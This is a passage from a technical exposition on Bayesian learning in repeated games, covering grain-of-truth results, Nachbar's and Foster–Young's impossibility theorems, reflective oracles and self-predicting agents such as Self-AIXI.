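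If one player, the teacher, instead chooses stag in every round, the learner's forecast probability of stag rises from 1/2 to 2/3, 3/4 and then 4/5, and the learner also chooses stag from round 4 at the latest. Over 100 rounds, the teacher earns at least 388 and the learner at least 397, compared with 300 each without teaching. Schipper identifies games like this, in which one outcome is better for both players than any other, as a class where players can adopt suitable learning rules and have no incentive to depart from them.

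Many games lie between these extremes. Wolitzky's example is the battle of the sexes, in which two players want to spend the evening together but prefer different outings. Each earns 2 if they meet at its own favourite, 1 if they meet at the other's, and nothing if they go separately. A learner led to the teacher's favourite earns 1, which is more than it would earn by going separately but less than the teacher's 2. If both players try to teach, each waits for the other to give in.

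Even players who agree on the best outcome may fail to reach it when both are patient. Wolitzky describes a game in which each player earns 1 if both choose B and nothing otherwise, and each believes there is a small chance that the other is committed to B. Cripps and Thomas proved in 1997 that this game has equilibria in which both earn almost nothing. The short-lived opponents in Levine and Fudenberg's theorem respond as soon as they expect the committed move, but a patient player also considers how its response will affect the rest of the game.

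## Can Bayesian players learn to predict each other?

When two Bayesian players play each other, each has to forecast an opponent whose moves depend on that opponent's own forecasts. Suppose each chooses a strategy for the whole game that is a best response to its beliefs about the other's strategy. Each will then test or teach its opponent whenever it expects that to raise its payoff over the game. Both can learn to forecast well if each prior gives positive probability to the strategy the other actually uses. It is hard to find priors that do this without assuming that the players understand each other from the start.

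### Merging of opinions

The main tool is a 1962 theorem by Blackwell and Dubins. Let P be the true probability distribution over everything that will happen, and Q a forecaster's prior. The theorem assumes absolute continuity, which means that every event with positive probability under P also has positive probability under Q. Then, with probability one, the forecaster's opinions merge with the truth, which means that after enough data, P and Q give nearly the same probability to every future event, including events that depend on infinitely many rounds.

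The simplest case is a grain of truth, which Levy (2015), in *Limits to Rational Learning*, defines by the equation

Q = λP + (1 − λ)P′.

Here λ is positive, and P′ stands for everything else the forecaster considers possible. If P is the true distribution and has weight w after some history, the forecaster's probability for any event is off by at most 1 − w. This weight depends on the ratio of the probabilities that P′ and P gave to the history. When the data come from P, the ratio's expected value after the next round never exceeds its current value. Because the ratio is also never negative, it converges with probability one. If it converges to zero, w approaches one. If it converges to a positive number, the forecasts from P′ converge to those from P, so the remaining weight on P′ does not make the forecaster less accurate in the limit.

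For example, suppose a forecaster gives 1% prior weight to the hypothesis that a coin is fair and 99% to Laplace's rule, and the coin is fair. If half the tosses are heads, the weight on the fair coin is about 7.5% after 100 tosses, 45% after 10,000 and 89% after a million. The forecaster's probability that the long-run frequency of heads is exactly one half rises as this weight grows. A forecaster who uses only Laplace's rule always gives that event probability zero, even though the forecast for the next toss approaches one half. Good forecasts for the next round are therefore easier to achieve than full merging.

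### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

Kalai and Lehrer applied merging to games in 1993. Their players repeat a game forever, see all past moves, and value later payoffs less. Each knows its own payoffs but needn't know the others'. The theorem assumes that every player best responds to its beliefs and that the actual distribution of play is absolutely continuous with respect to those beliefs. Then, for every ε > 0, with probability one, the distribution of future play is from some round on within ε of the distribution produced by some approximate equilibrium. In an approximate equilibrium, no player could gain more than ε by changing its strategy.

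Merging ensures that each player best responds to nearly correct forecasts of the actual course of play. But a player's beliefs about how the others would react to untried moves may stay wrong. Kalai and Lehrer therefore construct new strategies in which the others react to a player's deviation as that player expected. Since nobody deviates, the course of play stays the same, and the new strategies form an approximate equilibrium.

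Unlike the results on Thompson sampling, the theorem doesn't require exploration, because an equilibrium can be bad for everyone. For example, two players who never test each other can be in equilibrium while constantly defecting. Levy notes that players may also rotate among several equilibria rather than settle on one.

### A grain of truth in the prisoner's dilemma

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3/4 if both cooperate and 1/4 if both defect, and a player who defects alone gets 1. Let sₖ be the strategy that cooperates until round k or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. Then s₁ always defects, and s_∞ is the grim strategy from earlier. Suppose each player believes that the other plays one of these strategies and gives each strategy positive weight.

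After any defection, each player expects the other to defect forever, so its best reply is to defect too. Each player then only has to decide how long to cooperate while the other does, and each choice is one of the strategies sₖ. Each player's best response is therefore a strategy to which the other gave positive weight, whatever the exact weights.

As before, cooperating lowers a player's payoff in the current round by 1/4. Suppose a payoff in the next round is worth 0.9 times as much as a payoff now. A player then gains by delaying its defection by one round if the opponent has at least a 37% chance of cooperating in both this round and the next. If each player gives weight 1/2 to s_∞, 1/4 to s₁, 1/8 to s₂ and so on, this chance is 62.5% in round 1 and rises with every round of cooperation. So both players cooperate forever, and after ten rounds each is 99.9% sure that the other will never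 defect first.

Other weights lead to other equilibria. If a player is 95% sure that its opponent plays s₅, it defects in round 4, one round before it expects the opponent to defect, and both players defect from then on. The opponent gave s₄ some weight, so it learns to predict this too.

The class is tiny, however, and leaves out tit-for-tat, which resumes cooperation when the other player does. Adding tit-for-tat allows new best responses outside the enlarged class. Suppose a player assigns 80% probability to s₅ and 20% to tit-for-tat, with the same discounting. Its best plan is to cooperate for four rounds and defect in round 5. If the opponent cooperated in round 5, it must be playing tit-for-tat, so the player cooperates in round 6 to restore mutual cooperation. An opponent whose prior covers only the strategies in the enlarged class gives this plan no weight, because no sₖ returns to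 cooperation after a defection and tit-for-tat never defects first.

### Nachbar's theorems

No prior lets a player learn every strategy, because for every forecasting rule there is a sequence that it predicts badly. Players therefore can't guarantee a grain of truth just by making their priors as broad as possible. In *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1996; journal version 1997), Nachbar asked instead whether players can have priors over restricted sets of strategies that are still broad and also contain the players' own best responses. He found that for many games they can't. He gave a more general version of this result in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003; journal version 2005).

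Each player has a set of strategies, which we can think of as the strategies its opponent considers possible. The theorem concerns four conditions.

- **Learnability.** Whichever strategies the players choose from these sets, each player's forecasts for the next round become accurate, except perhaps in a vanishing fraction of rounds.
- **Caution and symmetry.** Take any deterministic strategy in one player's set and any rule that translates its moves into the other player's moves. The other player's set contains a strategy that makes the translated move in almost every round.
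- **Purity.** For every randomizing strategy in a set, the set also contains a deterministic one that makes only moves to which the first gives more than some fixed minimum probability.
- **Consistency.** Each set contains strategies that come as close as desired to a best response to that player's beliefs, at every point that the player thinks the game might reach.

Nachbar proves that in a large class of games no beliefs satisfy all four. If the players are impatient enough, the theorem applies whenever neither has an action that is always at least as good as its others. It applies at any level of patience if the most that each player can guarantee with a single fixed action is below its minmax payoff. A player's minmax payoff is what it earns by best responding when the opponent chooses its actions with the probabilities that hurt the player most.

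In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is always better, and both of these payoffs are 1/4. The theorem doesn't apply, so the class of strategies sₖ doesn't contradict it.

Matching pennies shows why the conditions conflict. The matcher wins 1 if the two moves are the same and loses 1 if they differ, and the evader's payoffs are the reverse. A fixed action guarantees the matcher only −1, which is less than its minmax payoff of 0. Suppose the matcher's set contains a deterministic best response s. By caution and symmetry, the evader's set contains a strategy that works out each move of s and plays the opposite, which Nachbar calls an "evil twin" of s. If the evader plays this strategy, learnability ensures that the matcher eventually forecasts the evader's moves almost perfectly. The matcher could then win nearly every round, but s continues to lose, so s isn't a best response.

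Purity extends the argument to strategies that randomize. A player who randomizes between moves must consider them equally good, so a deterministic strategy that always picks one of them would also be a best response. The 1996 paper largely left open whether the argument applies to players who both randomize and only approximately optimize. The later version shows that it does, because a deterministic strategy of this kind is still approximately optimal.

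Nachbar gives an example in which two players each put some weight on exactly three strategies for the other: always heads, always tails, and a fair coin toss each round. One best response is to pick any move in round 1 and then bet in every later round that the opponent will repeat its first move. Suppose both start with heads. From round 2 onwards, the matcher plays heads and the evader plays tails. After seeing heads and then tails, the matcher has ruled out both constant strategies and is certain that the evader is tossing a coin. It still believes this after a thousand tails in a row. Any reply to a fair coin is equally good, so the matcher may keep playing heads and lose every round after the first.

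Both players optimize and update correctly here, but each plays a strategy that reacts to the other's first move, and the other player gave that strategy no prior weight. Kalai and Lehrer's conclusion can therefore fail completely without absolute continuity. In the only equilibrium of repeated matching pennies, both players toss fair coins in every round.

Richer sets don't resolve the conflict as long as they satisfy the first three conditions. Each player is in effect certain that its opponent is less sophisticated than itself. If each player expects the other to remember at most k rounds, its own best response needs a longer memory. If each expects the other to follow some computer program, no program can carry out its best response.

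We can see what each condition contributes with two drivers who meet every day on a narrow road. Each keeps left or right, and each earns 1 if both choose the same side and 0 otherwise. A fixed choice guarantees 0 and the minmax payoff is 1/2, so the theorem applies. If we drop any one condition, some sets satisfy the other three:

| Condition dropped | Strategies in each driver's set |
|---|---|
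| Learnability | Every possible strategy |
| Caution and symmetry | Always left |
| Purity | Toss a fair coin every day |
| Consistency | Always left; always right; toss a fair coin every day |

Both drivers always choosing left is an equilibrium, and so is both tossing a coin. In each case, the drivers have correct beliefs about each other before they first meet, which is the coordination that learning was supposed to explain.

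The theorem implies that open-mindedness of this kind doesn't by itself guarantee a grain of truth, but Bayesian players may still reach equilibrium. *Belief Learning* points out that some variants of fictitious play converge in many games even though the players' best responses lie outside the sets of strategies they consider possible. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses reflective oracles to construct a class that meets Kalai and Lehrer's condition.

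### Rational players with private payoffs

Nachbar's result depends on which strategies the players consider possible. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, allow any prior and any method of learning from past moves, but add uncertainty about payoffs. Their game is matching pennies with a small random amount added to every payoff before play begins. The payoffs then stay fixed, and each player sees only its own. A player learns to predict the other if the average squared error of its next-round forecasts goes to zero. Foster and Young prove that if the random amounts are small enough, then for almost all payoffs, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other. Play also never comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium.

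The argument is simplest for players who care only about the current round. Such a player randomizes only if both moves give exactly the same expected payoff. For one draw of the random amounts, the evader might be indifferent only if it forecasts that its opponent will play heads with probability 0.49836..., and at any other forecast it makes one move for certain. By round 11 there are only 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible histories, and each leads to one forecast. The payoffs come from a continuous range, so the probability that any of these forecasts exactly equals the evader's point of indifference is zero. The same is true in every other round. The argument requires forecasts that don't depend on the player's own payoffs. This holds because the players' payoffs are independent, so a player can't learn anything about its opponent from its own.

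Both players therefore make a definite move in every round. If both forecasts were accurate, each player would be almost certain of the other's move. The matcher would then choose the same move as the evader, and the evader would choose the opposite of the matcher's move. These can't both happen, so at least one forecast must be badly wrong in every round.

Patient players are harder to analyse because each move also affects future play. If both players forecast well over many rounds, their expected payoffs must add up to about zero, because the game is almost zero-sum. Each can secure about zero by tossing a coin, so neither can expect much more. But a player who was nearly certain of the opponent's next move could earn more, so both must be randomizing throughout these rounds. A player who randomizes in every round must be indifferent between always making one move and always making the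 other during those rounds. Foster and Young show that this indifference again occurs for almost no payoffs.

They also extend the result beyond games like matching pennies. If normally distributed errors perturb the payoffs of any finite game, there is a positive probability that some player never learns to predict and that play stays away from equilibrium. This conclusion is weaker, because the errors may have turned the original game into one that resembles matching pennies.

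The theorem concerns what the players can predict about each other, so an observer may still find regularities in the averages. Under fictitious play in matching pennies, for example, the frequencies of heads and tails approach their equilibrium values. Each player's moves depend on payoffs that the opponent can't see, so the moves can look random to the opponent even though the player never randomizes.

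The result also depends on exact optimization and on a continuous range of payoffs. A player who accepts a slightly lower payoff can randomize when nearly indifferent. Noguchi showed in 2015 that, with suitable priors, players who respond smoothly and nearly optimally can approach approximate equilibrium even when the payoffs are perturbed. If the payoffs can take only finitely many values, each with positive probability, the players can have a grain of truth about each other's payoffs and strategies jointly. *Belief Learning* notes that if such players learn to predict each other and the actual game is matching pennies, their moves must approach fair coin tosses.

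### Learning only what rational opponents do

Nachbar requires players to be able to learn to predict any play that their sets allow, including play that neither would want to continue. For example, if one driver always keeps left, its evil twin always keeps right, and both earn nothing. *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) argues that players don't need to learn to predict such play, because a driver who could predict the other would change sides. Norman requires only that players learn to predict the play their own approximate best responses produce. Together with consistency, this is enough for play to approach an approximate equilibrium.

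An opponent that defeats this weaker requirement, which Norman calls an "evil genius", has to harm the other player while serving its own interests. The evader that reverses all the matcher's moves is an evil genius because it wins every round. The drivers have no such opponent, since the best response to "left" is "left".

Norman turns this into a test for games. He finds the most a player can earn from any action when the opponent plays a best response to it. In matching pennies this payoff is −1, below the minmax payoff of 0, so the conflict remains if the players are impatient enough. For the drivers it is 1, above the minmax payoff of 1/2, so their game avoids the conflict. The battle of the sexes also avoids it, because the best response to either outing is to come along.

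He then constructs a positive example for coordination games like the drivers'. Each player believes that the other remembers at most a certain number of rounds, and has a uniform prior over all such strategies. If this number is large enough, the players have approximate best responses that increasingly follow a simple plan of randomizing until they happen to coordinate and then sticking with that choice. Two drivers who toss fair coins have a 99.9% chance of choosing the same side at least once in ten rounds. Once they stick with that side, both can learn to expect it.

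The players must know a limit on each other's memory, because otherwise strategies that have behaved alike so far could still differ in unlimited ways later. The result also depends on the uniform prior. If two drivers have Nachbar's three-strategy prior and start on opposite sides, each may switch to the other's side, conclude that the other is tossing a coin, and never change sides again, so that they earn nothing forever. Norman's result thus shows that Bayesian players can learn to coordinate under reasonable priors, but not that they always will.

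*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) uses Norman's relaxation to study agents based on language models. It proves that if such agents update their beliefs about opponents' strategies and best respond in the long run, their play approaches equilibrium without extra training or coordination. The proof assumes a grain of truth and does not explain why independently built agents would have one.

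### Approximate but never exact equilibrium

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem guarantees only approximate equilibria, and they asked whether play must also approach exact ones. Levy shows that it does not have to, even if every player's beliefs contain a grain of truth.

His game has six players, who each choose L or R. Two of them, C and D, spend long stretches playing L, and the other four then want to play L as well. Occasionally C and D both play R. On these occasions, each of the other four earns nothing from R, and from L it expects

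c − (p₁ − 1/2)(p₂ − 1/2)(p₃ − 1/2),

where c is the probability it gives to C playing L, and p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities that the other three play L. In fact C is certain to play R, but the four players wrongly set c at a tiny number δ³. They are then indifferent, and willing to randomize, if each plays L with probability 1/2 + δ. With δ = 0.01, an error of one in a million in the beliefs moves each player's probability from 50% to 51%.

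Levy makes δ shrink from one such occasion to the next, for instance in proportion to 1/√n on the n-th. The sum of δ³ over all occasions is then finite, so the total error is small enough for the beliefs to contain a grain of truth. But the sum of δ² is infinite, and it determines how much evidence accumulates that the players aren't tossing fair coins. The long stretches of L between these occasions put any later reward or punishment too far in the future to make the biased odds part of an exact equilibrium. An observer who watched the whole infinite game could therefore distinguish actual play from any exact equilibrium with certainty.

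The difference appears only over an unlimited horizon, because Kalai and Lehrer had already shown that play approaches exact equilibria over any fixed number of future rounds. Levy's example also relies on precisely chosen payoffs, and he leaves open whether this can happen with typical payoffs or with only two players.

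## Can a prior include opponents who reason the same way?

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies only when each player's prior gives weight to the other's actual strategy. A Bayesian player's strategy is a best response to a mixture, and it is usually more complex than any strategy in that mixture. Two Bayesian players therefore need a class of strategies that contains the best responses to mixtures of its own members.

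Adding the missing strategies one at a time doesn't work. Suppose player 1's best response lies outside the class that player 2 considers possible. Player 2 can add it, but this changes player 2's mixture and perhaps player 2's best response, which may now lie outside player 1's class. If player 1 adds that strategy, player 1's best response may change too. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes the goal as a fixed point, a class that already contains the best responses of players whose priors cover it.

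The players can't simply simulate each other either. If each runs the other's program to find its next move, player 1 simulates player 2 simulating player 1, and so on without end. A halting oracle doesn't help, because it can't answer questions about players who consult it.

### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proposed a solution in 2015. Their reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Does program T, given input x, output 1 with a probability above p?" The program may toss coins and consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

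Suppose a program checks whether it will output 1 with a probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no.

- If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, so the answer should have been no.
- If the oracle always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so the answer should have been yes.
- If the oracle answers yes 60% of the time, the program outputs 1 only 40% of the time, so the oracle should always have answered no.
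- If the oracle answers yes exactly half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the rules let the oracle answer at random.

Only the last case is consistent. With a threshold of 0.3 instead of 1/2, the oracle would have to answer yes 70% of the time. Doing the opposite of a forecast defeats every computable predictor, but here it only makes the program's output random.

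Matching pennies works the same way. Suppose the matcher's program plays heads if the oracle says the evader is more likely than not to play heads, and tails otherwise. The evader's program plays tails if the oracle says the matcher is more likely than not to play heads, and heads otherwise. If the evader were more likely to play heads, the matcher would always play heads, so the evader would always play tails, which is a contradiction. Assuming the evader is more likely to play tails leads to a similar contradiction. The evader must therefore play each side half the time, and by the same reasoning so must the matcher. The only consistent oracle answers thus produce the game's equilibrium, even though neither program contains an instruction to toss a coin.

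The oracle also handles programs that may never halt. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.2, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle answers as if the probability of 1 were some number between 0.5 and 0.8, dividing the remaining 0.3 between the two outputs. A player can find this number by asking whether it is above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the answer, and so on. Ten questions locate it to within about 0.001, without the player running the program.

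*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) proves that no single program can solve the halting problem with every reflective oracle. It also gives an algorithm for approximating a reflective oracle. The algorithm numbers all possible questions, and at stage k it looks for a table of approximate answers to the first k questions. To check a table, it runs the programs in those questions for k steps and looks for contradictions. If every extension of the current table fails, the algorithm goes back and changes an earlier answer. Each stage has only finitely many tables to try, so the answers eventually settle, but nobody can tell when. A program can thus approach the oracle's answers in the limit, just as it can approach the forecasts of the universal mixture.

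### A class that contains its own best responses

The strategies that a program can carry out with the help of one fixed reflective oracle include all computable strategies. A program can list this whole class, though it cannot list the computable strategies alone. Every program defines a strategy in the class, since the oracle fills in the probabilities of any moves that the program fails to make.

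The class contains a mixture that dominates it. Suppose the prior weights sum to one and a program can compute them to any precision. With the oracle's help, the program can also estimate the probability that each strategy assigned to the moves so far. It can then update the weights by Bayes' rule and forecast the next move, so the mixture is itself a strategy in the class.

The usual simplicity weights, 2^(−K), add up to less than one, so the mixture's probabilities do too. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor make up this shortfall with a program that queries the oracle about itself. To forecast the next move, the program divides by the probability that its own completed version gave to the earlier moves. It gets this number from the oracle, so it doesn't need to simulate itself. The result may differ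 slightly from the mixture, but it gives every sequence at least wᵢ times the probability that strategy i gives it, where wᵢ is strategy i's weight.

Best responses to the mixture are in the class too. With the oracle, a player can estimate the expected payoffs V(a) and V(b) of two moves to any precision. The difficulty is a tie. If the payoffs are equal, no estimate will ever prove it, and a program that waits until it is sure which move is better will wait forever. The player instead writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

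(1 + V(a) − V(b))/2,

where both payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2. If V(a) is 0.6 and V(b) is 0.5, the probability is 0.55, so the oracle answers yes and the player chooses a. If the payoffs are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may answer at random, but then either move is a best response. A player with more than two moves compares each one with the best so far.

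A Bayesian with a prior over this class can therefore best respond with a strategy from the class, and so can an opponent with a prior over the same class.

### Bayesian players who know the game

Leike and colleagues presented their class as the first large one with a grain of truth, but they were mainly interested in players who don't know the game. They stated that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem immediately applies to known repeated games, provided every player also knows that the others are Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom coauthored the earlier paper, point out that it didn't prove this or explicitly construct the class of strategies that the theorem needs. They do both, and show that players don't need to know that the others are Bayesian. They also extend reflective oracles from two symbols to any finite number, which makes it simpler to treat players with different sets of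 moves.

In their version, each player uses the dominating strategy as its forecast of every opponent and best responds to it. Play then approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium, as in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. In matching pennies, players who care mostly about the current round end up choosing heads and tails about equally often. A Bayesian always has a deterministic best response, but it typically lies outside the class. The best responses inside the class use the oracle to break ties.

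### Players who don't know the game

A grain of truth isn't enough for Bayesian players who are unsure of the game itself. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two players unknowingly play matching pennies, where a win pays 1 and a loss 0. The matcher repeats heads, heads, tails, and the evader always plays heads, so the matcher averages 2/3 per round and the evader 1/3. Each has a prior like the "threat" prior described earlier, which predicts a payoff of zero forever if the player departs from its pattern. Each therefore keeps to its pattern, although the matcher could win every round by always playing heads, and the evader could do so by repeating tails, tails, heads.

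Knowing the payoffs would break this deadlock. The evader would see that tossing a coin earns 1/2 on average whatever the matcher does, so no belief about the matcher could justify settling for 1/3.

In unknown games, both papers use Thompson sampling instead. The players start with a prior over every environment that a program can compute with the oracle, and they needn't know that they have opponents. From one player's point of view, the game and the other players' programs together form a single program that uses the oracle, so the prior gives the true environment positive weight. Thompson sampling with a suitable prior is also a program that uses the oracle, so a player's opponents can be Thompson samplers too. The earlier theorem about a single Thompson sampler then applies to each player, so the probability that the player's strategy is within any chosen ε of a best response tends to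 one.

This result covers far more games than the Bayesian one. The game can be one endless interaction in which each player sees only part of what happens, as long as a program can compute its rules. But the conclusion is weaker, because it shows only that players become more likely to respond near-optimally in each round. Players also generally don't learn what would follow moves they have stopped making. The prior weights must also add up to one, because otherwise a player who samples an environment from them may fail to draw one. The standard simplicity weights don't add up to one, so they would have to be adjusted first.

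### Why the impossibility theorems don't apply

This class satisfies three of Nachbar's four conditions: learnability, caution and symmetry, and consistency. It violates purity, which requires every randomizing strategy to have a deterministic counterpart in the class that avoids the moves the randomizing strategy is very unlikely to make. Wyeth and colleagues number all the programs and construct a strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle for the move program t is more likely to make and does the opposite. Any deterministic strategy in the class is program k for some k. In round k, program k makes a move that the constructed strategy never makes, so program k can't be its counterpart. When the constructed strategy reaches its own number, it queries the oracle about itself and has to toss a coin, like the contrary program above.

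The "evil twin" that tries to reverse all of a matcher's moves can't always win, for a similar reason. A matcher who is indifferent between heads and tails leaves the choice to a coin toss by the oracle. The twin can ask how likely each move is, but it can't see how the toss will come out. If the toss is fair, reversing the move it expects wins only half the time.

Foster and Young's theorem concerns payoffs drawn from a continuous range, for which a player is almost never exactly indifferent between moves. The class here is countable, so almost all such payoffs lie outside it and the theorem still holds. For games inside the class, the oracle can create the ties that Foster and Young rule out. Many programs in the mixture sometimes run forever, and the oracle fills in their missing probabilities. According to Wyeth and colleagues, this lets it influence the forecasts enough to make two moves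 exactly equal in value. In Foster and Young's setting, a player's forecasts can't depend on its own payoffs, so nothing can adjust them to create a tie.

### What the players have to share

All the players must use the same reflective oracle, which is a strong assumption because many such oracles exist. Suppose each of the two drivers from earlier asks the oracle which side the other is more likely to choose and then picks the same side. One reflective oracle may have them both keep left, another may have them both keep right, and a third may have each toss a coin. If the drivers consult different oracles, one may keep left while the other keeps right. Assuming a shared oracle therefore assumes some of the coordination that the theory of learning was meant to explain.

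Wyeth and colleagues call the common oracle a critical assumption and say it is hard to justify. They speculate that it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. Opponents who use no oracle are not a problem, because the class contains every computable strategy whichever oracle the player has.

Nobody can carry out these strategies exactly either. The convergence theorems don't cover the approximations a real player would need, and they don't bound how many rounds play takes to get near equilibrium. Dominance limits the total log loss of the forecasts, but a long-lived player may need good forecasts far into the future before its behaviour settles. The equilibrium can also be a bad one, such as constant defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

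Finally, the prior can include opponents who reason the same way, but not every opponent who can compute the mixture's forecasts. If the players' oracle is one that a program can approximate in the limit, an opponent with a halting oracle can compute the mixture's forecast to within 0.01 in every round and play the move that seems less likely. The mixture then gives each actual move a probability of at most 0.51, so it loses at least 0.97 bits in every round, even though the opponent follows a fixed rule.

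### Agents that predict themselves

The players discussed so far forecast their opponents' moves but not their own. In 2023 Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that also forecasts its own future moves. It picks the move that looks best if it later acts as it predicts, so it does not have to plan every later move in advance. Their argument that it comes to act like AIXI assumes that its own strategy is in the class it learns from, but they did not construct such a class. Wyeth and colleagues show that the strategies based on a reflective oracle form one, though another technical condition in the argument remains unproven.

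Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world, while *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* merges them. Each hypothesis describes a "universe", the agent together with its environment, and the agent updates on its own moves as well as its observations. When it considers a move, it infers what the world is probably like given that it makes that move, which is evidential decision theory. Causal decision theory instead treats the move as an outside intervention that carries no information about what others are doing at the same time.

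The two theories disagree when the opponent may be a copy. In an example adapted from the paper, two identical agents play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the earlier payoffs, and each cares only about the current round. Each gives a probability of 10% to the hypothesis that the other runs the same strategy as itself. The remaining 90% goes to the hypothesis that the other's strategy is a separate draw from the same prior. If c is the current probability of a copy, the agent thinks the other is more likely to cooperate, by c, if it cooperates than if it defects. Its expected payoff from cooperating therefore exceeds that from defecting by

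0.75c − 0.25,

so it cooperates when c is above 1/3.

Each agent initially assigns a probability c of 0.1 to its opponent being a copy of itself, and both defect. Copies always make the same move, whereas separately drawn strategies match only by chance, so every matching round is evidence for a copy. If each round of mutual defection rules out half the remaining prior weight on separately drawn strategies, c rises to 0.18, 0.31 and then 0.47. This takes c above the 1/3 needed for cooperation, so both agents cooperate from round 4 onwards. If strategies that always defect against a defector hold more than about 22% of the prior weight on separately drawn strategies, c never reaches 1/3 and both agents defect forever.

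Cooperation in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma is never a Nash equilibrium, because a player who cooperates could gain by defecting while the other player's strategy stays the same. The paper replaces Nash equilibrium with a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's strategy is best given its own beliefs, including beliefs about what its move implies about the others, and the actual course of play matches those beliefs. In the related *embedded equilibrium*, the agents share one description of how their strategies are connected, for example through common genes or a common designer. If the agents instead treat their own strategies as unrelated to the others', play in a repeated game follows the same course as in a Nash equilibrium.

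These agents approach a subjective embedded equilibrium in repeated games if their priors contain a grain of truth, which must now cover the agent itself. To show that such priors exist, the paper extends reflective oracles to whole universes. It also constructs an alternative, the *reflective universal inductor*, a universal predictor that programs in its own class can consult.

The new equilibrium allows cooperation partly because it relies on beliefs that the agents may never test. Two agents who always cooperate can each believe that if they defected, the other would too. Nothing they see contradicts this belief, even if their programs are unrelated and either could in fact gain by defecting.

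The prior probability of a copy also matters. The paper argues that a simplicity prior should favour copies, because a universe with two identical agents takes roughly half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. That comparison holds for any particular pair, but there are vastly more pairs of different agents than of identical ones, so the total weight on copies depends on how many bits it takes to specify "the same agent again". If it takes about three bits, the odds against a copy are roughly eight to one, which is close to the 10% in the example.

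## What if only part of the opponent's behaviour can be predicted?

An opponent may control only part of a sequence. Suppose every second bit is 0 and the opponent chooses the others, perhaps by working out the predictor's forecast and playing the less likely bit. If no program can reproduce these choices, no computable hypothesis describes the whole sequence, even though half of it is easy to predict.

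In many learning problems, only part of the data can be predicted. Software that learns to read handwriting receives an image, then its label, then another image. The labels follow a fairly simple rule, but there may be no good model of which image comes next.

Dominance alone doesn't prove that a mixture will learn the zeros. Suppose a hypothesis of weight w predicts 0 in every even round and treats the opponent's free bits in the other rounds as fair coin tosses. It loses n/2 bits over n rounds, so the mixture loses at most n/2 + log₂(1/w). But this limit applies only to the total loss. If some free bits are easy to predict, the mixture loses less than one bit on each of those, and can then lose bits on the zeros without exceeding the limit. An opponent might even use the free bits to spell out "bit 1,000 will be an exception", and announce a new exception each time the last one fails to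 appear.

### What the universal mixture learns

Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, proved that the normalized universal mixture learns to predict the predictable bits of a sequence, whatever the other bits are. If a computable rule predicts infinitely many of the bits and is always right when it makes a prediction, the probability that the mixture assigns to the correct values of those bits approaches one.

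The mixture can be thought of as running a randomly chosen program that prints bits one at a time. Of the programs that have printed the past bits x, some print 0 next, some print 1, and some never print anything again. The unnormalized mixture's probability for 0 is the weight of the first group divided by the total weight of all three. Normalization leaves the third group out of that total, so that the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to one.

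Suppose the next bit should be 0 under the rule. Because the rule is computable, anyone running a program that prints 1 instead can detect the error and stop the program there. The program then describes the string x1 (the bits so far, x, followed by 1) and also marks where it ends. Marking the end takes extra bits, and by a theorem of Lempp, Miller, Ng and Turetsky, the total weight of such descriptions becomes negligible, along any infinite sequence, compared with the weight of all programs that begin by printing the string. The programs that print 1 therefore become negligible compared with those that print 0.

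This argument doesn't limit the weight of the silent programs, and an opponent can make it large. The opponent approximates the mixture's probabilities from below. Whenever the approximate weight of continuing with some bit exceeds 2^(−100), the opponent plays the other bit. Each move removes more than 2^(−100) of the weight, so the process must stop, and the two possible next bits then have a combined weight of at most 2^(−99). But a short program can carry out the same procedure, print the same bits and then wait forever. Its weight is 2^(−13) up to a constant factor, so the unnormalized mixture assigns a probability close to 1 to the sequence having ended.

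Lattimore and colleagues use this construction to show that the unnormalized mixture can fail when every even bit copies the bit before it. Infinitely often, its probability for the right bit falls short of one by a fixed amount. The proof seems to carry over to the zeros, because a program can delay outputting each 0 until it has found the next free bit. The mixture still eventually gives the right bit a higher probability than the wrong one every time, so from then on the failure increases its log loss but causes no wrong guesses.

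The theorem for the normalized mixture gives no bound on how long learning takes, and it covers only deterministic rules. It remains unknown whether the mixture would learn a probabilistic rule, such as that each even-numbered bit is 0 with probability 90%.

### A mixture that can copy its own forecasts

Both gaps close if the class contains a hypothesis ν that assigns probability 1 to the bit 0 in every even round and copies the forecasts of the mixture ξ in every free round. If ν has weight w, dominance gives ξ(x) ≥ wν(x). The probabilities of the free bits are the same on both sides and cancel, so the mixture's total log loss on the even rounds is at most log₂(1/w) bits. If w = 2^(−20), the mixture gives 0 a probability of one half or less in at most 20 even rounds, whatever the opponent does in the free rounds.

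The universal mixture's class has no such hypothesis, because no program can compute the mixture's forecasts. Programs with a reflective oracle can. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, uses this to show that a mixture over such programs learns every computable rule of this kind, including rules that only give a range for the next bit's probability. If dₜ is the distance from the forecast to the range in round t, then

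E[Σₜ dₜ²] ≤ (K + C)(ln 2)/2,

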